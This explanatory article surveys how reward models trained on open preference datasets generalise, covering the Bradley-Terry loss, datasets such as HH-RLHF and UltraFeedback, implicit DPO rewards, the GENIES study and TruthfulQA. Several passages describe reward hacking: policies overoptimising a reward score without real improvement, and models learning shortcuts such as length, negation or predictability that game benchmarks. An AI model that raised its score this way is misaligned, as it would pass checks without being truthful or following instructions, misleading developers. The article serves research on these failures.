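# How well reward models trained on open preference datasets generalise to truthfulness, instruction following and other tasks

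## How a reward model is trained on public preference data

A reward model is a language model that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, meant to express the answer's quality. Developers train reward models because they have no formula for many of the qualities they want from a chatbot, such as helpfulness or clear writing. People can, however, compare two answers and say which they prefer. The reward model learns from thousands of these choices, and developers then use it to score answers that no person has read.

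Collecting preference data takes time and money, and large companies mostly keep theirs private. Other developers rely on open preference datasets, which anyone can download. Shen, Sharma and Qin observe in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that these developers often use the same few datasets. A reward model trained this way has learned from particular prompts, answers and labellers' tastes, but its users then apply it to other material. It generalises well if it still gives higher scores to better answers there. This can be checked fairly reliably for truthfulness (whether the statements in the answer are correct) and instruction following (whether the answer does what the prompt asked, including its length and format), because quality in these tasks is more than a matter of taste.

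### From a judgement to a preference pair

Suppose a prompt asks for one sentence stating the boiling point of water on top of Everest. Answer A is one sentence and correctly gives about 70 °C. Answer B is three friendly paragraphs and gives 100 °C.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA turns such material into training data. Three to five people compare the two answers independently. Each picks a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and writes down a reason. The scale has no zero, so annotators must prefer one answer unless they declare both invalid. The researchers keep the three judgements that lie closest together, average them and round. If the Everest pair received −3, −2 and −2, the result is −2, so A becomes the "chosen" answer and B the "rejected" one.

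The team dropped 10% of the pairs because even the three closest judgements lay more than two points apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878. Part of that rise comes from the filter removing pairs on which people disagree.

The usual training method ignores the written reasons and uses only the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and which answer people preferred. The Everest pair doesn't record whether people preferred A because it is true, because it obeys the one-sentence limit or because it is short. A reward model that learned to prefer shorter answers would fit this pair as well as one that learned to check facts.

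### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Training starts from a base model, often one that already works as an assistant. The developer replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as

$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the list of numbers by which the network represents prompt $x$ followed by answer $y$, and $u$ is a list of weights of the same length. Training adjusts $u$ and usually the rest of the network too.

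The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

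$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the annotators had mistakenly labelled B as chosen, the probability of the recorded choice would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. The gradient on the score difference is proportional to one minus the probability of the recorded choice, so noisy labels harm training because a mislabelled pair like this one has a gradient more than four times as large as the correctly labelled pair.

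Adding 10 to both scores, which makes them 12.0 and 10.5, changes neither the probability nor the loss. The added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) write this in *HelpSteer2* as $r' = r + f(x)$, where $f$ may be any function of the prompt $x$. They note that an answer scoring 4 on one prompt therefore need not be better than an answer scoring 2 on another. Nor does a positive score mean that an answer is good. The size of the gap between two scores for the same prompt does matter, and widening it from 1.5 to 3.0 raises the predicted probability from 82% to 95%. Researchers at Anthropic compared such predictions with real choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Models trained only on judgements of helpfulness predicted new choices from the same source very accurately, while models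 also trained on judgements of harmfulness were slightly underconfident.

A developer who needs comparable scores can train on ratings instead. HelpSteer2 annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness and three other attributes, and Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict those ratings.

The standard measure for either kind is pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared the plain Bradley-Terry loss with seven alternatives on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 pairs. The plain loss had the highest accuracy, at 93.8%, and six of the alternatives scored between 92.3% and 93.7%. The seventh, which treats each answer separately as good or bad, scored 87.6%. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%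 by giving more weight to pairs with a strong preference. Each result comes from a single base model and a single benchmark, so differences of about a point are weak evidence that one method is better.

### The open datasets

If the loss matters little, the data must matter more, and open datasets differ widely in who wrote the text and who judged it. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with its models and pick the better of two replies at each turn, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), more than 13,000 volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations and ranked the replies. Stanford researchers built SHP from existing Reddit comments instead of recruiting people. SHP pairs two comments on the same post and counts the later one as preferred if it has the higher vote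 score, because an earlier comment may score higher only because it was visible for longer.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of people to rate four answers to each prompt. NVIDIA used paid human annotators for HelpSteer2. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), added specialists with science degrees, software experience or fluency in the relevant language. The Skywork collection recombines older data, and most of its labels come from ArmoRM, another reward model, which was trained on data generated by GPT-4.

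The table gives the sizes that the datasets' creators report, with two exceptions. The HH-RLHF figure comes from *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023), which reports 161,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs in the public release. The pair count for OpenAssistant comes from Cui and colleagues.

| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Source of answers | Labels from |
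|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | about 170,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | People |
| Stanford SHP | 385,563 pairs | Posts in 18 Reddit forums | Reddit users | People, through votes |
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages in 35 languages; 17,966 pairs | Volunteers | Mostly volunteers | People |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts; 340,025 pairs | Six public datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 |
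| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts with two answers each; 7,118 pairs in the preference version | Over 95% from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users share conversations | Mostly NVIDIA's models | People |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs, ties included | ShareGPT and WildChat, a larger and newer set of user conversations | 17 models | People, many of them specialists |
| Skywork 80K | 81,973 pairs | Mostly generated by Llama models | Mostly Llama models | ArmoRM (59,539), people (13,930), GPT-4 (8,504) |

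Other open collections include the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 mixture, as well as PRISM and Community Alignment, which both record the preferences of people in several countries.

Datasets differ in what they count as "preferred", and the difference is large for truthfulness. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. Stanford's dataset treats the more popular Reddit comment as preferred, but Stanford cautions that this comment is not necessarily the more factual one. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness separately. In HelpSteer2, human ratings of helpfulness correlate strongly with ratings of correctness (0.94) but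 barely with answer length (0.08).

UltraFeedback's prompts include all the questions in TruthfulQA, a well-known test of truthfulness, so those questions are not new to a reward model trained on the full dataset.

Later users also reshape the data. UltraFeedback offers up to six pairs per prompt, but the popular "binarized" version keeps one. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that this version labels the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Many of these pairs contain an excellent answer and a clearly weaker one, which are easier to learn to tell apart than two good answers.

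To measure how much the choice of data matters, Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model separately on four datasets. It scored 66.1% on RewardBench after the original HelpSteer, 73.9% after HH-RLHF, 79.1% after OpenAssistant and 88.8% after HelpSteer2, which has by far the fewest conversations of the last three. A small, carefully labelled dataset can evidently beat a much larger one, at least at sizes below the 26 million pairs that the Skywork team later curated. The exact margins are less certain, because a reward model can score well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs by learning their layout. Wang and colleagues point out that the correct answers in those pairs put the result in a box, while the wrong ones put it under a heading.

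### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Cui and colleagues tested their reward model, UltraRM, this way, and using it to select answers improved the chat model's results considerably.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further and changes the model that writes the answers, known as the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. To stop the policy drifting too far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

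$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where KL measures how much the policy's probabilities have moved and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Developers also use reward models to filter data. Liu and colleagues built most of the Skywork collection from four large synthetic datasets, which they filtered with the reward model ArmoRM. They averaged its scores for the two answers in each pair, then kept the top 30% of pairs in mathematics, the top 30% in coding and the top 10% of the rest. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from larger models. They suspected that it generalised poorly to the larger models' answers because these differed from its training data, and they corrected the ranking by hand, subtracting 0.1 or 0.05 from the scores of the weaker models' answers.

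These uses require different things of a reward model, so "generalises" has at least three senses. In the weakest sense, the model ranks new pairs correctly. The version of UltraRM trained only on GPT-4's ratings agreed with human labels on an average of 66.8% of pairs across four datasets, compared with 54.5% to 60.1% for the older open models with results on all four. Human labels are noisy, so even a good reward model shouldn't be expected to reach 100%. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, argue that any fixed set of labelled pairs covers too little of what users ask. They search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases on which two reward models disagree most, and have a judge decide only those cases.

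Picking the best of many answers is harder than picking the better of two. The best answer must outscore every rival, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that the reward model scores one of them far too high. If a reward model ranked the best answer above each rival with 90% probability, and its errors were independent, it would find the best of 16 answers only about 21% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and the second-best answer is often good enough, but high pairwise accuracy still doesn't guarantee that a reward model can reliably pick the best of many answers.

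The most demanding sense is that the reward model trains a policy whose answers people prefer. Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the score, even if nothing else improves (overoptimisation). Wang and colleagues ran RLHF with their HelpSteer2 reward model, which had 88.8% pairwise accuracy on RewardBench. The policy's score on MT Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, rose from 7.96 to 8.13, but its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They ran TruthfulQA as multiple choice and suspect that the training prompts included too few questions of that kind, so the drop may reflect the format more than a loss of truthfulness.

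### Prompt shift and response shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a reward model was trained on and the data it has to score. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) divide it into prompt shift and response shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In prompt shift, the questions change. In an example from Stanford, a model trained on preferences from a cooking forum does poorly on a forum about cars. In response shift, the questions stay the same but the answers come from a different source, typically a newer language model.

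RLHF inherently causes response shift. The feedback covers one distribution of answers, but the optimised policy produces another, which may include lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the data (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore recommends preference data from a model closely related to the policy. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2022. It put newly trained policies in front of its crowdworkers roughly every week for five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons. Users of a public dataset can seldom do this, because its answers come from whatever models were current when its makers collected them.

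Lin and colleagues used the distinction to compare two kinds of reward model. The explicit kind is the one described so far. The implicit kind is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

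$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which contains only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The rest of the formula can go directly into the loss, and after training it can also be used to score answers. An answer has a high implicit reward if the trained policy gives it a much higher probability than the starting model did.

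The team trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models of two or seven billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. The explicit models were more accurate in 52% of head-to-head comparisons on new pairs from the same dataset, and in more than 90% on other datasets. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit models' accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

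Three of the settings mix both kinds of shift, and some of their test sets are closer to the training data than they seem. Nectar, for example, takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The other two settings isolate one shift each. For prompt shift, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles, and the same people labelled both. For response shift, the models ranked new answers by Llama 3 models to UltraFeedback prompts. The implicit models did worse in both settings, though this comparison used only the smallest language model.

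The result was not uniform, as implicit models trained on the Arena votes slightly outperformed explicit ones on UltraFeedback and Nectar. Distribution shift reduced accuracy far more than the choice between explicit and implicit models did. The smallest explicit model fell from 77.5% on UltraFeedback to an average of 65.6% elsewhere, and its implicit counterpart fell from 74.8% to 62.0%.

Razin and colleagues later refuted a popular explanation for the gap, which was that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and that this is harder. They tested it with a puzzle that involves finding a closed route that visits every point of a network once. Their implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit one, even though it couldn't produce a single correct route.

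The researchers attribute the gap to how the two kinds of model handle wording. A training step on an explicit model raises the score of a new answer if the network represents it as similar to the chosen one, and these representations largely capture meaning. A training step on an implicit model changes the probabilities of particular words, so making one phrasing more probable can make another with the same meaning less probable. In a small demonstration, both kinds of model learned to prefer four stock phrases of agreement to four of disagreement. When the researchers paraphrased the phrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance.

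Their larger experiment used six language models of one to eight billion parameters and trained them either on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. These are the average accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
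| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

So the implicit models do worse when the wording changes but can do better when the subject changes. It is unclear how widely the advantage on new subjects holds. Lin and colleagues had also tested UltraFeedback-trained models on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit model 71.7%, though with a different language model and a narrower set of problems. On the newer benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), an implicit model also scored lower, at 55.4% compared with 61.9% to 70.0% for four explicit models, but these models were all trained on different data.

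The last row of the table matters more for choosing a dataset. After training on mathematics alone, both kinds of reward model ranked 97% of new mathematics pairs correctly, but ranked chat and code answers at chance level.

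## The GENIES experiments: whether reward models learn to judge instruction following

A reward model that drops to chance on chat after training on mathematics has not learned what makes an answer good in general. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and broader study, trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, for 69 combinations of tasks. It found much better transfer between subjects that look as different as mathematics and chat, but also found reasons to distrust that transfer.

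The team was interested in answers that people cannot check. A developer could train a reward model only on answers that most people can judge, such as a grocery list for a healthy meal, and hope that it also learns to judge answers that few people can, such as a proposed breakthrough in AI safety research. Nobody can test that directly, so the researchers used stand-in tasks for which they knew the right answers.

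### The 69 shifts

Each shift consists of a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. Every item has an instruction, an answer that follows it and an answer that doesn't. In one item, the instruction is to name Saturn's largest moon, and the two answers are Titan and Europa. The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model that Meta released in early 2023 without training it as an assistant. The researchers turned it into a reward model by fine-tuning it on about 650 source pairs with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. They then measured its pairwise accuracy on the target.

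Most of the shifts are what the team calls "extreme", meaning that the source and target differ a great deal but the target isn't designed to mislead the model. The subject may change from cooking to mathematics, the problems may become harder, or the answers may switch to Spanish. Other extreme shifts move from ordinary text to puzzles unlike anything on the internet, or from answering history questions to writing a story about someone who is good at history.

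The remaining shifts test whether a model has learned the wrong explanation of why the good answers are good. The source data fits more than one explanation, and the target data distinguishes between them. In one source dataset, for example, the better answer is always the shorter one, and in its target the better answer is always the longer one. A model that learned to prefer short answers instead of judging quality would fail on the target.

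ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets entirely, and GPT-4 filtered them. Another 33 mix existing and generated text, and ChatGPT usually wrote only the bad answers. The other 11 come from earlier work. An undergraduate checked about two dozen items from each of seven datasets and agreed with the labels 94% of the time, except on a dataset that asks which of two Reddit comments got more votes, where agreement was 61%.

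That exception is also one of the few datasets based on real human preferences. Most of the others pair a clearly right answer with a clearly wrong one, which makes them much cleaner but also much narrower than HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. GENIES is therefore better evidence about what a reward model learns from clear but limited examples than about models trained on tens of thousands of noisy preferences. It is also a coarser test of instruction following than later benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and IF-RewardBench, which include answers that differ only in the detailed constraints they meet.

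### Elicitation and differential elicitation

A low score on the target can have two causes. The base model may lack the knowledge, as when a model that has read little Spanish has to judge Spanish answers. Or it may have the knowledge, and training on the source failed to bring it out. To tell these apart, the researchers measured three accuracies on each target:

- $S$ is the accuracy after training on the source.
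- $T$ is the accuracy after training on the target itself, with whichever of seven training methods works best. It stands for what the base model is capable of.
- $Z$ is the accuracy of a simple rule that involves no training, which is to pick whichever answer the base model finds more predictable.

From these they calculated

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

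Elicitation is roughly the share of the model's capability that training on the source data brought out. Differential elicitation is the share that this training added beyond the simple rule.

For example, a model trained on Python problems was right on 58.8% of pairs from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The predictability rule was right on 40.7%, and a model trained on TruthfulQA itself on 93.9%. Elicitation is therefore 58.8 / 93.9, or 63%, and differential elicitation is (58.8 − 40.7) / 93.9, or 19%. Guessing at random would be right on 50% of pairs, giving 53% elicitation and 10% differential elicitation rather than zero, which matters for several of the results below.

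$T$ is also an imperfect measure of capability, as the team acknowledges. Training on the target can teach a skill the base model never had. For instance, a small LLaMA model learned to solve puzzles about ordering materials by density with 99% accuracy. Training can also teach a dataset's quirks, and for some targets the researchers measured $T$ on a version of the dataset without the quirks they knew of.

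### Good transfer, then failures on the probing shifts

Results on the extreme shifts look impressive, with an average elicitation of 85%. After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy (87% elicitation). After training on easy visual puzzles written out as text, it scored 75% on much harder ones. After training on normal Python, it judged programs in an altered version of the language with 96% elicitation.

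Yet the average *differential* elicitation was only 7%. On most of these targets the predictability rule already did well without training, probably because the bad answers were incompetent in ways that made them hard to predict. This may partly explain why transfer looks so much better here than in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, where models trained on mathematics failed on chat.

On the probing shifts, elicitation fell to 53% on average, about what guessing would give. In one of the failures, the target dataset offers the responder a reward for disobeying instructions. In a simplified example, the prompt requests an animal that barks, forbids capital letters and offers $100 for an answer in capitals. Other targets require a deliberately wrong answer or use trick questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which many people answer quickly and wrongly.

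To check whether the models that did well on extreme shifts were also prone to these failures, the team tested some of them on the probing targets:

| Trained on | Tested on | $S$ | $Z$ | $T$ | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 63% | 19% |
| Python problems | Requests for wrong answers | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 45% | 25% |
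| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 50% | −3% |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% | 12% | −1% |
| Visual puzzles | Trick questions | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 13% | −24% |
| Visual puzzles | Echoing a user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 98% | 44% |

The failures differ in kind. On rewards for disobeying, accuracy is a little below 50%, so the model is failing to tell which answer is right more than it is favouring the answer that earns the $100. On requests for unhelpful answers and on trick questions, it is wrong about seven times as often as it is right, so it consistently applies some other standard. The last row shows a success, in which a model trained on visual puzzles rarely rewarded an answer for repeating the user's mistake. A model trained on general instructions and exam questions did slightly worse than guessing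 on the same test.

Arguably, not every failure is a fault, since many developers would be happy with a reward model that always favours accurate answers. The team chose instruction following as its standard because a developer can in principle specify any other behaviour through instructions, which doesn't work if the model ignores unusual ones.

### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a benchmark that recurs throughout research on truthfulness, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed the questions to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a language model is likely to produce because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you would have seven years of bad luck.

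The team wrote 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it reliably got right. They wrote the other 380 without that check. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" passes. The researchers scored informativeness separately. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

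The task is easier for a reward model, because it only has to rank a true answer above a false one. The predictability rule ranks fewer than half of the GENIES pairs correctly, as expected if the misconceptions are the more familiar text. After training on general instructions and exam questions, LLaMA-30B had a differential elicitation of 25%, or an accuracy of roughly 64%. It still preferred human misconceptions in some pairs, but less often than the rule did.

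The 94% accuracy after training on TruthfulQA itself probably overstates the model's ability to judge truthfulness. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a simple classifier identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy on a two-choice version of the benchmark without seeing the questions. It used six features of the wording, such as length and hedging. The most useful was negation, since 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to rely on the same features.

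The original multiple-choice version was weaker still. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a decision tree could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* presents the two-choice version, which the benchmark's creators made in response. It also reports that larger models no longer do worse, and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. The finding about GPT-3 therefore applies to models of its time, though the distinction between a familiar answer and a true one remains just as useful.

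### Do reward models favour text that resembles the internet?

Clymer and colleagues propose that their reward models learned to recognise a persona, a kind of character common in internet text, rather than to judge whether an answer follows the instruction. Such a character may be helpful and well informed, but may also want money and believe that broken mirrors bring bad luck. The hypothesis fits the failures well, but it may be too flexible, because it can explain a preference for accurate answers on one test and for inaccurate ones on another, depending on which persona one assumes.

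Predictability gives a more definite version that can be tested. The rule behind $Z$ gives each answer $y$ of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) the average log probability

$$L(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and picks the answer with the higher value. This is the same as picking the answer with the lower perplexity, $e^{-L}$. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens.

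The fine-tuned model chose the answer that was more predictable to the base model, as this rule does, on 70% of the target pairs, but it chose the answer that followed the instruction on only 66%. Across the shifts, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the rule's, and it was more likely to be wrong on the pairs that the rule got wrong.

This needs an explanation because a reward model has no built-in preference for predictable text. Its last layer starts out random, and swapping the labels "good" and "bad" in the training data would reverse its scores. Accuracy after training on the target was close to 100% almost everywhere and hardly correlated with accuracy after training on the source, which is evidence against the explanation that the base model handles predictable answers better.

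Another possibility is that the model learned predictability as a cue. The predictability rule was right on 78% of the source pairs for extreme shifts and 67% for probing shifts, so it would have been a useful shortcut. If so, the model should share more of the rule's mistakes when the rule works better on the source pairs. This relationship was weak, with a correlation of only 0.2.

They also trained models on sources where the rule does worse than chance. A model that learns from predictability should then prefer the less predictable answer, and be more accurate on targets where the rule is less accurate. Instead, the correlation between the model's accuracy and the rule's disappeared. This is some evidence against the idea that models learn predictability as a cue, but it is not decisive, because many of those sources were so narrow that models could have used other shortcuts. It also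 shows that the link between the model and the rule depends on the training data.

The researchers are most interested in the explanation that features common in pretraining data are more salient, so models learn them more readily during fine-tuning. Helpfulness and agreeableness would be examples. Predictability would then be a by-product of the features the model learns rather than one of those features. The researchers describe their evidence for this as weak, and their experiments don't measure salience directly.

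### Larger models and a few extra examples

The team repeated the experiments with models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Accuracy on extreme shifts rose with model size, and faster than the predictability rule's accuracy did. Average accuracy on probing shifts did not improve. The larger models also shared more of the rule's mistakes, so whatever caused the resemblance did not weaken with size, at least within this range.

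Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.90 with that of the 30-billion-parameter model. This suggests that developers can test remedies on smaller models, which need less computing power.

Changing the training data had a much larger effect than changing the model size. The researchers replaced 6 of the 650 training pairs with pairs from the target distribution, and for most of the shifts they tried, this changed the result greatly. On the test about echoing a user's mistake, accuracy rose dramatically. The preference for short answers persisted even when 10% of the training pairs contradicted it. A large public dataset is likely to contain at least a few examples of many unusual situations, so the failures in GENIES may be less common in models trained on one. But diverse data doesn't help with situations that nobody has thought to include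 or knows how to label.

### Evidence from newer reward models

Later studies have used different experiments to test parts of this account on newer models. The strongest support for an influence from pretraining comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and models built on Google's Gemma to words about love and relationships. Llama and Gemma show the same difference before any preference training, in the probabilities they assign to these words.

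The team then trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, over a hundred times as many as in GENIES, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a further comparison with models built on Alibaba's Qwen still showed a gap with that many pairs. These experiments show that a reward model's base model can matter even after a realistic amount of preference training, but they concern one-word answers about values, so they don't show that a reward model inherits misconceptions.

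*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It examines how adding a few words before a prompt changes which answer a reward model prefers. The base models started with distinct biases, but their preferences became similar after training on the same data, and the paper concludes that most of the bias came from the training process. The two studies are compatible if preference data overrides the base model's tendencies only on matters the data covers well.

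The evidence on predictability itself is more limited. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured whether five reward models gave higher scores to answers that were more predictable to one language model than to others. The correlations averaged about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Because the measure subtracts the predictability shared by all the language models, it captures a preference for one model's style and can't show whether reward models favour predictable text in general.

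LLM judges show a related preference for low-perplexity text. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025), three models that checked mathematical solutions were more likely to call a solution wrong when its perplexity was high. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference, but the language of an answer still affected the preference when perplexity was equal.

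### Reading the model's internal representations

If the base model already represents whether an answer follows an instruction, looking for that representation might work better than retraining the model and hoping it learns to judge instruction following. GENIES compares more familiar kinds of training with several methods that look for this representation.

Mass Mean Shift (MMS) runs the base model on good and bad answers and records the outputs of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. It subtracts the average output for bad answers from the average for good ones, which gives a direction from "bad" to "good". For a new pair, it checks which answer lies further along that direction, using the 48 heads that best classify the source data. Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) is similar but uses the network's layers, and it can add a prompt that asks the model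 to consider how well the answer follows the instruction.

Two other methods try to detect truth instead. Both append a question about whether the response follows the instruction, answered "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident and opposite values, without labels. Contrastive Representation Arithmetic (CRA), the team's own hybrid, also uses the labels. Because the two versions differ by only one word, features such as length should cancel out.

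The remaining methods are LoRA, prompt-tuning and few-shot classification. Prompt-tuning learns a few artificial input tokens and leaves the network unchanged. Few-shot classification places five source examples in the prompt and then applies the predictability rule. The researchers compared all seven methods on the 15 shifts that make up the GENIES benchmark. A method that matched the best target-trained accuracy on every shift would have a differential elicitation of about 48%.

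| Method | 15 GENIES shifts | All extreme shifts | All probing shifts | Accuracy when trained on the GENIES targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | 12% | 7% | 14% | 86% |
| LAT, simpler prompt | 9% | 1% | 13% | 84% |
| CRA | 9% | 3% | 10% | 85% |
| LAT, longer prompt | 4% | −3% | 11% | 80% |
| CCS | 4% | −20% | 16% | 53% |
| LoRA | 4% | 7% | 9% | 94% |
| Few-shot | 1% | 2% | 0% | 61% |
| Guessing | −1% | −24% | 8% | 50% |
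| Prompt-tuning | −1% | −6% | 9% | 84% |

*The first three columns of figures give average differential elicitation.*

MMS ranks first, but its lead over LoRA depends largely on which shifts were tested. The researchers chose the 15 shifts partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage, and the two methods tie on the extreme shifts. Much of the gap also comes from one shift, from short to long answers, where LoRA got almost every pair wrong because it had learned to prefer shorter answers. MMS scored 63% on that shift, while guessing would have scored 52%. Without it, the average gap in the detailed results falls from 6.5 points to 2.5.

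CCS has the highest score on the probing shifts, mostly because the predictability rule does so badly on them, but it does little better than guessing when trained on the targets themselves. Even MMS was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts, so the direction it finds often has little to do with instruction following. A clearer advantage of the methods based on internal representations is that their confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better than LoRA's did.

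Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found similar problems in Llama 3.1. They tested CCS and related methods on pairs of mathematical solutions. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation generally reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt was about correctness. The researchers suspect that the methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model. They tested true and false statements, not reward models, but their results support Clymer and colleagues' suspicion.

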